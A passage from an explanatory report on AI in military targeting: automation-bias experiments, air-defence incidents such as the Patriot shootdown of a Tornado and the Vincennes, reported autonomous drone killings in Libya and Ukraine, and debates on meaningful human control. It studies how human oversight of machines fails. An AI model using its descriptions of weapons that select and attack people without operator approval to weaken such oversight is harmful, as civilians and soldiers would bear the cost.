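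Rejected recommendations, however, lower the time available per target. The official count covers only targets that American forces struck, but reviewers also spend time on the ones they reject. If the software had proposed 3,000 targets to yield 1,000, the same 20 people would have had under five minutes to review each one.

So 86 seconds should not be quoted as the time an officer actually had. The formula does show that commanders, not the software, set the time for review when they choose how many people to assign and how many targets to strike in a day.

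### Whether people correct the machine

Even with enough time, a reviewer may accept the software's recommendation without questioning it. Several recent experiments have looked for this tendency, called automation bias, in simulated military tasks.

The largest study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; final version 2024), surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant looked at ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds per picture to tell from the wings and tail whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

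People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the likelihood depended on how much they knew about AI. Those with the least background switched in an estimated 20 per cent of cases, those with a little more in 25 per cent, and those with the most in 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. The pattern fits that conclusion, but switching includes taking good advice as well as bad. Participants had also scored only 53 per cent in practice, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to keep their first answer.

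Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much stronger effects. Participants saw eight images in a row, each for about two thirds of a second and marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before choosing whether to fire a missile in the simulation. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong, and the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

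| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision on whether to kill | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

It made little difference whether the robot had a human form. People changed their identification 65 per cent of the time even when a plain machine gave its verdict in a text box. Agreement from the machine also raised people's confidence by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although it was random and gave them no information. In a real headquarters, two signatures on a target could create the same unfounded confidence if the second signatory only repeated what the software had told the first.

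"Overtrust" is perhaps a harsh word for what these participants did. They were unsure of their memory, could not look at the picture again, and never learned whether the robot had been right, so taking a second opinion was sensible. The experiment still shows how easily a worthless recommendation can replace a person's judgement when that person cannot check the evidence.

Military samples give a more mixed picture. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all rounds with AI advice, and civilians in 9 per cent. When only the rounds with wrong advice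 were counted, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

That substantial difference counts against the idea that soldiers will inevitably defer to machines. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain it, but they can't show this because the cadets differed from the civilians in many ways and took the test three years later. If the cadets' rate carried over to an operation in which software made 50 wrong recommendations, people would still approve about four of them.

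*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports Australian experiments in which participants chose whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled what was on the screen. In simple scenes, where participants felt confident in what they saw, the labels made no significant difference.

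These findings are more consistent than the headline numbers suggest. People relied heavily on the machine when they could no longer see the picture, much less when they had a guide to check against, and not measurably when they could see for themselves. Their ability to check may explain the difference, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. If it does, an officer judging a building from a database entry and a summary of intercepts is closer to Holbrook's participants than to the Australians.

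### Time pressure and the feeling of responsibility

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to play drone operators. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, sometimes with AI advice. Some scenarios were clear, while in others an attack could kill enemies but also put civilians at risk. After each choice, participants rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100. The average rating was 75 when they decided alone and 69 when they had AI advice. It was 73 with 15 seconds to decide and 71 with 4.

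The drop in felt responsibility was modest, and most participants still felt largely responsible. Their decisions varied with the kind of scenario, but the study reports no effect of the AI or the deadline on them. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), by the same researchers, cadets worked with an aggressive AI, a cautious one or none, and their decisions in the hard cases did shift with the AI's advice. Participants again reported feeling less responsible with either AI than with none.

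The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people follow a machine more. Salatino and colleagues cite two civilian-style tasks. In one, people had 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an AI's plan for unmanned vehicles, and they caught fewer of its errors when rushed. In the other, which used luggage X-rays, a shorter deadline hurt performance with or without software assistance. *Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint about cadets and officers in a simulated bombing task, found that participants were more likely to make a wrong choice when the AI recommended it, even when the advice was obviously bad, but that a tighter deadline didn't make this worse.

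The minutes in the review table may still matter, because all of these experiments compared a few seconds with a few more. None gave participants a quarter of an hour to call another analyst or ask for a fresh picture, which is what extra time would mean in a targeting cell.

### The opposite error

A reviewer can also reject correct advice. Researchers call this algorithm aversion when the reviewer has good reason to rely on the machine. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under stress, so more trust in the machine would have saved the passengers.

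The West Point study reports that cadets and civilians both rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. The paper says that it kept only rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but its totals, 1,592 rounds for the civilians and 516 for the cadets, are almost exactly what one would expect for *all* the easier rounds with AI advice. If it did include all of them, the 45 per cent includes people who were right from the start and had nothing to change. Until this is cleared up, the study can't support the conclusion that aversion to AI advice is the bigger problem.

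Aversion may also change with experience. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on teams of people and AI, finds that trust drops quickly after a failure and recovers slowly. A targeting cell that has just had a bad strike might therefore reject good recommendations for weeks.

Officers can err by approving a bad strike or by rejecting a legitimate one, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. A force that tells its officers to doubt every recommendation will stop more bad strikes but also lose more legitimate ones, and some of the launchers it spares will fire on its own troops. The errors harm different people, though, and the law presumes civilian status, so it does not treat the two errors alike.

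### What a laboratory cannot show

Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures. Several people, including a lawyer, usually review a real target. They have trained for the work, can often ask for more evidence, and may face an investigation if they are wrong. They therefore have a better chance of deciding correctly than the study's volunteers.

Other differences between these experiments and real targeting make the problem worse. Nobody in the experiments had worked six nights in a row or had a commander waiting for the list. Participants also used the machine for only a few minutes, while an officer may use it every day for a year. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people make more errors of this kind with automation that is constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen 500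 good recommendations in a row is poorly placed to spot the next bad one. Experiments in which the machine is wrong half the time may understate that danger.

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) came closer to studying long-term use by having 62 American cadets work with either a robot or a human adviser for three months before testing them on moral choices. The adviser's latest recommendation could still change cadets' views after that time. Most of those who had moved away from protecting civilians shifted again when the adviser recommended it, often back to their original view.

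Research on serving officers has mostly been about their attitudes. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary, Paul Lushenko's surveys of American military personnel found that some trusted AI in principle but were conservative about how forces should use and oversee it. That is encouraging, but questionnaire answers about oversight may not predict what people do when they have already reviewed dozens of targets in a shift.

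Bad approvals can also result from standing procedures, which Kahn and colleagues note may tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who follows such a procedure shows no automation bias, so testing her for it would not reveal the problem. The fault would lie with whoever wrote the procedure.

### Proposals for redesigning the review

Critics of these systems often conclude that human approval at this speed is a formality. War on the Rocks accepts much of this criticism. It argues that existing review can't work at machine speed, so armed forces should rebuild it, partly with AI. Software could remind a commander of relevant precedents or an ally's objections. A second AI could act as a "red team", challenging each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds before a person sees it. The system would also have to keep records that let investigators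 reconstruct why it proposed a target.

A second program could be useful, since it doesn't tire and could examine every target. It would help most if it used different information from the first. If both relied on the same out-of-date entry for a building, the second program would miss the error too, and the officer would get the same wrong answer from both.

Another proposal, from Holbrook and colleagues, is to require a period of deliberation before the machine's advice appears, or to show the advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI, but the task was planning healthy meals, which is very different from military targeting. Holbrook's own results also suggest that having people commit to an answer first isn't enough. The participants did this, and most still abandoned their answer when the robot disagreed.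 A delay is more likely to help if the officer can use it to examine new information.

Displaying the software's uncertainty helps only if the confidence score is accurate, as with the controller that Lowrance and colleagues propose. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it wasn't, while young civilians hardly distinguished between the two. But in this experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right, so paying attention to it couldn't help the cadets.

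If two reviewers each miss 40 per cent of bad recommendations and their mistakes are unrelated, together they should miss only 16 per cent. But two officers who look at the same blurred picture with the same label from the machine will tend to make the same mistake, so the second should start from the raw evidence, without seeing the label or the first officer's verdict. Even then, her judgement may not be fully independent of the machine's if she has used it before. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three non-military experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away.

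Reviewing a sample of targets takes less time than reviewing them all. Suppose a force picks 50 of the day's 1,000 approved targets at random and gives each a two-hour review before the strike. That takes 6,000 minutes, about 42 per cent of the working time of 20 reviewers. If 2 per cent of all the targets are wrong, there is a 64 per cent chance that the sample contains at least one of them. A commander could therefore learn from the sample that there is a problem, but most of the 20 wrong targets would stay on the list. To measure directly whether officers' approval makes a difference, a force could also add known non-targets to the queue and count how many the officers reject, with a safeguard to remove them all before anyone fires.

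There is little evidence from military use that any of these remedies work. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of civilian research which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it for themselves. The review also found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. War on the Rocks concedes that questioning the machine can use up the time the machine saves. Twenty reviewers on 12-hour shifts can spend an hour on each of 240 targets a day. Reviewing 1,000 targets a day at the same rate would take 84 reviewers.

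## Weapons that select and attack targets themselves

With an autonomous weapon, people do their checking before launch, when they set what it may attack, where, and for how long.

### From activation to attack

The Israeli Harpy, which dates from around 1990, is a small propeller-driven aircraft that carries a warhead and searches for and attacks air-defence radars. Before launch, operators load a route, a search area and a description of the signals from the radars it should attack. The Harpy then flies to the area and circles, though it may circle over the wrong place if jamming disrupts its navigation.

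The Harpy's receiver measures incoming signals, and its software compares the measurements with a stored description called the target profile. A match means only that the measurements fall within limits that somebody set. A radar next to a hospital matches as well as one in a field, because the profile contains nothing about hospitals. When the Harpy finds a match, it dives on the radar and explodes. If it runs low on fuel without finding a match, it is designed to destroy itself, but self-destruct mechanisms sometimes fail and leave live explosives on the ground.

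A weapon that uses a camera needs a more complicated profile. Its trained program scores each object by how closely it resembles a target such as a military truck, and somebody has to set the score at which the weapon attacks. With a high setting, the weapon hits fewer dairy lorries but fails to attack many real military trucks. At any setting, it checks for people standing beside the truck only if the engineers built in a separate test.

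### Why air defence came first

Navies automated early because anti-ship missiles gave them little time to respond. A missile flying just above the waves at 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, appears over a ship's radar horizon at roughly 25 kilometres and arrives about 83 seconds later. A ship's Phalanx gun can hit it only over about the final 1,500 metres. The missile covers that distance in five seconds, too little time for an officer to look at the evidence and give an order.

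Phalanx therefore has its own radar and performs every step itself. It searches for objects that approach the ship as a missile would, aims, fires about 75 rounds a second, corrects its aim and moves on to the next target. It can't query an object to check whether it is friendly. In February 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate USS *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of chaff, metal strips that the battleship USS *Missouri* had released to confuse missiles, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*.

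Keeping the Phalanx gun under tighter human control creates the risk that it may not fire when a ship is attacked. In May 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was on standby and did not fire.

Aegis, the combat system on larger American warships, can track more than a hundred objects at once by radar, and its missiles reach much farther than Phalanx's gun. The crew usually order each shot, but they can also activate rules under which the system fires by itself, in case more missiles arrive than people can handle. Patriot, the US Army's land-based air defense system, offers a similar choice.

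Because of cheap drones, much smaller weapons are now getting some of this automation. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* reports that in July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, a system that detects and tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them.

The case for automatic fire is strong when the target is a missile, because a missile has nobody on board and may kill the defending crew if they hesitate. The case is much weaker when many aircraft with people on board are also flying in the area.

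### A Tornado over Kuwait

Early on 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The battery had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as Patriot's, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had been following its self-defence rules of engagement.

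A Patriot crew's screen shows the computers' conclusions as icons rather than the aircraft itself, as MIT Technology Review explains, so that night the crew saw the symbol for a missile. They had about 60 seconds to decide, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

The Tornado's identification equipment should have answered a coded radio challenge to show that the aircraft was friendly, but it did not respond. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected a power failure and that the equipment had seemed normal to the airmen. The Register (2004) notes that the system's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were also broad, and a Tornado descending to land met them.

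FlightGlobal adds that the battery was in "autonomous mode", which in a Patriot unit means that it is working without its usual connection to headquarters, not that it fires by itself. A person approved the shot.

American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed procedure, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). If they were right, the procedure was largely at fault. The British board of inquiry noted that the crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado because its course was changing.

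On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. FlightGlobal also reports a third incident, in which an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it. Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the invasion, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that time. If the system mislabelled one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine real missiles. A crew that believed every missile symbol could then be wrong about three times in ten, even though the system was right about almost every aircraft. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that Patriot needed much more restrictive rules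 of engagement if it couldn't tell an aircraft from a missile. The coalition controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft in the air was American or British.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, studied all three incidents. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets. It also criticised the equipment used to identify aircraft. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the panel as saying the problem was "not exactly a surprise" and reports its puzzlement that nobody had properly fixed it. Some people working in offices years before the war could therefore have prevented the deaths.

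### An airliner over the Gulf

On 3 July 1988, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, shot the Airbus down seven minutes later with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, had the ship's Aegis recordings, which showed an aircraft climbing steadily within a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian code. But sailors in the ship's control room reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. One operator had picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and linked it to the Airbus. The crew sent repeated radio warnings and got no answer. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing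 of a possible threat.

Fogarty's team thought that stress and expectation had distorted how the crew read their instruments. The memory of the *Stark*, a year earlier, probably made this worse. The displays had faults too. Altitude appeared as a number on a small screen, so an operator had to compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, and the large screens in front of the captain didn't show altitude at all.

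Kahn and colleagues claim that the crew overrode a correct identification by the machine, which goes further than the Navy's findings. Aegis held correct data on the aircraft's height, course and code, but people had to work out from the data what the aircraft was. Letting Aegis fire by itself would not necessarily have saved the passengers, because the outcome would have depended on the rule the crew had activated. Aegis might still have killed them if the rule had been to attack any unidentified aircraft approaching from Bandar Abbas.

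### What the people added

The crew in Kuwait accepted an incorrect result from the machine, while the crew in the Gulf misread accurate data. Neither keeping a person in the loop nor trusting the machine would have prevented both accidents.

The Patriot crew had the formal power to refuse but no grounds for doing so. Their only other evidence, the missing radio reply, also pointed to an enemy. On the *Vincennes*, the crew introduced the error themselves. But the captain of a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, also tracked the Airbus and correctly judged that it was no threat, so human judgement could have saved the airliner.

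In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air-defence systems, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that decades of automation turned operators from active controllers into supervisors, who mostly watch and then have seconds to judge whether the machine is wrong. They find that operators often lack the understanding and information to make that judgement. They worry that states have come to accept such limited control as normal through long use, without openly agreeing to it.

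Accidents can't show how often supervisors fail, because nobody opens an inquiry when an operator decides not to fire on an airliner.

### Weapons that nobody can call back

An air-defence crew can switch its system to manual control. Many loitering munitions keep a link to an operator, who can call off the attack, but others operate without one. Ordinary drones also operate without a link when the enemy jams their radio signal.

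Suppose an operator flies a drone towards a tank and marks it on the screen while the picture is clear. Software then tracks that part of the image from frame to frame. If jamming cuts the link 500 metres out, the drone carries on and hits the tank. Wood and colleagues call this "last mile targeting" and distinguish it from autonomy throughout an engagement. The operator chose the tank but can't call off the strike after the link is lost, even if the crew climb out with their hands up.

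Now suppose the tank drives behind a barn after the link is lost. One drone might lose sight of it and crash in a field, in which case the operator's choice still limited what it could attack. Another might search for something else that looks like a tank and dive on that. The second drone has selected the target itself, and no person has seen what it hit. Both drones could have the same camera and computer, so an onlooker couldn't tell them apart.

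News reports sometimes blur this difference. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents human control. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, however, says that forces had until then used machine vision at scale only to lock on to a target that an operator had already chosen. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, similarly says in tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju* that both sides already use guidance in the last stretch of flight, while autonomous choice of targets is in the early stages of combat testing.

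Percentages can mislead in the same way. Zavadska (2026), in *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds*, reports that a Ukrainian system automates 95 per cent of the process of intercepting Russia's Shahed attack drones. The remaining 5 per cent could be a person approving the target or just putting the interceptor on its launcher. A Shahed has nobody on board, so it matters less here whether a person approves the target, as long as no crewed aircraft is nearby.

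### Three reports of machines that chose their victims

Since 2021 several reports have claimed that an autonomous weapon attacked people. The evidence for them varies widely. A manufacturer may know exactly what its weapon did but gains from making it sound impressive. Wreckage can show what equipment a weapon carried, and sometimes what its software could do, but not always what happened in the last seconds before the attack. Official investigators may have the best access, but in a war they usually belong to one of the sides.

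The earliest of the three cases is from Libya, where forces allied with the government in Tripoli used drones and loitering munitions against retreating troops in 2020, according to a United Nations panel of experts that reported the following year. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter with a warhead, and said that such weapons could attack without a data link, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". It did not say that a Kargu-2 had attacked in that mode or that anyone had died, though many newspapers took the report to mean that a robot had killed people on its own. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* also notes that nobody confirmed a death. The manufacturer, STM, later denied that the drone could select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button, though it had an interest in saying so.

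The report of ten Ukrainian drones has a more direct source but no better evidence. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told *New Scientist* about a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar roughly two years earlier. The drones flew three to five kilometres to a stretch of the front, then switched to what he called "Terminator" mode, searching for and attacking targets with no communications link or video. Operators later flew other drones over the area and reported that "a couple of soldiers and one truck" had been hit. Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication* adds that Kokhanovskyy wasn't at the test and said the military never used the method more widely.

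The interview is a second-hand account, so Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) is too generous in calling it the most compelling evidence yet that an AI has killed people at its sole discretion. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* describes Kokhanovskyy's statements as the only evidence, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. The later flights could show that two soldiers and a truck had been hit, but at a busy part of the front a shell or a piloted drone might have hit them. The date is also uncertain, since Glavnoe places the test during a counteroffensive, which fits 2023 better than 2024.

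There is also some reason to believe him, because he was describing something Ukraine's defence ministry forbids and his results were modest. At most three of the ten drones hit anything, unless several struck the same target. He nevertheless said everything the drones found in the area would be dead. A weapon set up that way would also attack soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, both of whom the law protects, unless its profile can recognise them.

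The third case has physical evidence. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Meduza reports that Ukrainian investigators believe the drone was autonomous, partly because the drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the six or so in the group was transmitting. Inside, investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its data weren't encrypted, so experts could see stored pictures of the terrain and code showing which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise.

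The missing antenna doesn't show that the drone selected its own target, because a simple missile that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need one either. The code is better evidence, since it suggests that the drone could search for a type of object. Officials let reporters photograph the modules in two similar drones, but the *Times* article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Nvidia recognised the module from photographs, which confirms what the part was but not what it did in flight.

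| Case | Who makes the claim | Wreckage | Official finding | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | UN panel, on what the weapon could do; maker denies it | None made public that shows which mode it was in | UN panel, but not of an autonomous attack | None |
| Ten Ukrainian drones, about 2024 | A drone maker who was not present | None | None | None |
| Russian drone, Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Ukrainian officers and investigators | Yes, but reporters saw only that of similar drones | By Ukraine, one of the warring sides | Partial: Nvidia identified the computer |

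The Zaporizhzhia case is the strongest of the three. The drone was probably built to choose its final target, but it is much less clear whether that choice caused the deaths. According to The Insider, the operators had sent the drone to that petrol station, where its software was to pick out a target, probably the propane tanks. The drone never reached them because it failed to get round a building and exploded nearby. A drone programmed to attack a tank that a person had chosen could have hit the same building.

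Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports analysts' view that such weapons leave machines to interpret the laws of war, but this drone only compared pictures. A person could have asked whether the attack was lawful when deciding to send explosives to a petrol station in a city, where customers are as likely to be present as propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS calls the attack the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous system, but cautions that the technology is not autonomous at every stage of an operation, according to Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*.

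More such cases are likely. Meduza reports that, according to Ukraine, Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and that Ukraine is testing its own in occupied Crimea. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes two other Russian models, the V2U and the MS001, with the same kind of computer. Investigators may find it hard to establish what these weapons do. In the Patriot and *Vincennes* inquiries they could at least question the crew, but Small Wars Journal points out that a weapon without a link may leave no operator's log and no video.

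### Weapons that go on learning

All these weapons can run on software that stays the same during a mission. A weapon could in principle also update its software using what its sensors record in combat, for example to adapt to new camouflage. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* calls this continual learning and argues that it would make testing less valuable.

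If engineers run a fixed program through 1,000 independent, realistic trials and it never attacks the wrong object, they can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate in those conditions is below 0.3 per cent (three divided by the number of trials). If the weapon then rewrites part of its program after a day of fighting, the engineers have not tested the new version. Ten munitions that each learn from a different day produce ten untested versions. The enemy can also influence what the weapons learn. For example, a force that parks decoy tanks beside real ambulances might unintentionally teach a weapon to associate ambulances with tanks.

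No fielded weapon is publicly known to learn in this way, although a secret one can't be ruled out. Homeland Security Newswire says that neither the ten Ukrainian drones nor the Zaporizhzhia drone did so. Instead, people collect combat data, retrain the software and load a new version. Tom's Hardware reproduces a June 2026 post which says that more than 100 companies have access to real footage for training Ukrainian systems to hunt enemy drones. Engineers can test each new version before release, but under the pressure of war they may not. Small Wars Journal notes that armed forces built their approval procedures for equipment that stays much the same for years, while an update can change what a drone does within a week.

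Fixed limits on a mission would not entirely solve the problem. A munition that kept learning could stay within its square kilometre and its one hour but change how it identifies a military truck. JURIST reports that in April 2026 the chair of the UN talks on autonomous weapons called on states to ensure that a weapon can't significantly modify its own mission parameters.

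## What counts as human control, and what states require

Few governments object to human control of weapons, but governments disagree about what a person must know and do for that control to count, and how long before the explosion they may act. A commander who sets limits on a munition, then launches it and leaves it to operate for an hour, has controlled it in one sense. Campaigners, philosophers and diplomats have argued since 2013 about whether that is enough.

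### How "meaningful human control" acquired conditions

The British campaign group Article 36, named after the weapons-review article of Additional Protocol I, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on British policy. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) lists the group's three requirements. First, those who plan and launch an attack need adequate information, including why any particular object was identified as a target. Second, a person must start the attack by a positive act, which on a natural reading excludes the arrangement at the crossroads, where the weapon fires unless someone objects within twenty seconds. Third, the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

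The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly, partly because people could use it without agreeing on what it meant. In *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini credit it with "constructive ambiguity" but also call it "little more than an empty box" until someone says what makes control meaningful.

In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, proposed a much stricter standard. It requires a commander to have full awareness of the target area, be able to react to any changes since the attack was planned, have time to deliberate, and be able to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

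*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing for diplomats at the UN talks, starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not really control anything. Roff and Moyes treat the word "meaningful" as a reminder that somebody still has to work out what control requires.

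Their own answer has four elements. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the place where it will operate. A person must act while that information is still current, and there must be a way to intervene in time. Finally, someone must be accountable. These elements apply before a war (in design, purchasing and training), during attacks and after the war.

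The element of timely intervention is weaker than it sounds. Roff and Moyes allow it to come from "another system, process, or human", and "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days. A timer that destroys a munition after an hour could count towards human control without anyone intervening. They also concede that it is hard to say how much of each element is enough, and they regard where to draw the line as a political choice.

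### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for such control, neither of which mentions whether a person is in the loop or presses a button. The first, *tracking*, requires that the system be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts about its environment.

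*Tracing* requires that the outcome of the system's operation lead back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

The loitering munition that the commander sent to the crossroads for an hour illustrates both conditions. Her reasons are to stop the enemy's ammunition trucks and to avoid killing villagers. To test for tracking, one can change a fact that matters to those reasons and see whether the munition behaves differently. If a green dairy lorry replaces an army truck and the munition still dives on it, the munition fails the test, because her concern for the villagers had no effect on what it did.

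But "the system" can include people and procedures as well as the munition. If the commander changes the time of the attack to avoid the lorry's usual run, the system as a whole responds to her concern even though the software is the same, but it will fail on any evening when the lorry leaves late.

The commander meets the tracing condition if her training taught her that the munition misidentifies some lorries as army trucks and she accepts that a driver's family could rightly blame her. She doesn't meet it if her only information came from a brochure. When an intelligence program supplies the munition's targets, one team knows why delivery lorries end up on the target list and another knows how the munition uses the list. The driver's death can then be traced to many people, but none of them understood the whole system.

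One condition can be met without the other. A commander who knows that a munition can't recognise a dairy lorry, and launches it when dairy lorries are on the road, satisfies tracing, but the munition fails tracking. A very good classifier that nobody in the ministry understands might satisfy tracking but fail tracing. Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack, and an officer who approves a list of targets at six seconds each may fail both.

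The conditions explain well why a human approval can be worthless. They are less useful for deciding whether a force may use a particular weapon, because they do not specify how reliably the weapon must respond to the facts. A munition that spares 95 dairy lorries in 100 responds to the facts, but not very well. The conditions also need an outside standard, such as the law, to determine which reasons are "relevant". Otherwise, if a commander did not care about the villagers, a munition that killed them would still follow her actual reasons.

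### Each attack, or the deployment as a whole

The main dispute is whether people must always exercise judgement and control when a system selects and engages a target, or can sometimes do so indirectly, before the system makes its selection. The chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons put this question to governments, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records.

Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) objects to autonomous weapons on legal, ethical, accountability and security grounds. Several of these support requiring human control over each attack. Whether an attack is lawful depends on who is there at the time, and a person who approved it an hour earlier may not know that. It is also easier to hold someone to account for a decision to attack one truck than for a decision to have a weapon search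 an area. In a Human Rights Watch statement to the expert group in September 2026, Bonnie Docherty welcomed the draft's emphasis on the role of people in the use of force.

Roff and Moyes infer that because Article 57 addresses the people who plan or decide on an attack, its drafters expected precautions to be taken for each attack. A general who orders a campaign cannot take these precautions for everyone below, because the general doesn't know the conditions at each attack. In their view, a weapon therefore may not go from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to.

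Roff and Moyes call for human control over each individual attack because they worry that governments will otherwise stretch the word "attack". If a day-long search over fifty kilometres counted as a single attack, one legal judgement at dawn would cover every strike until nightfall. Roff and Moyes acknowledge, however, that the law does not say how close together in space and time several strikes must be to form one attack. This weakens the rule considerably, because four munitions over one crossroads for one hour might count as a single attack, and the commander's decision before launch would then already meet the requirement.

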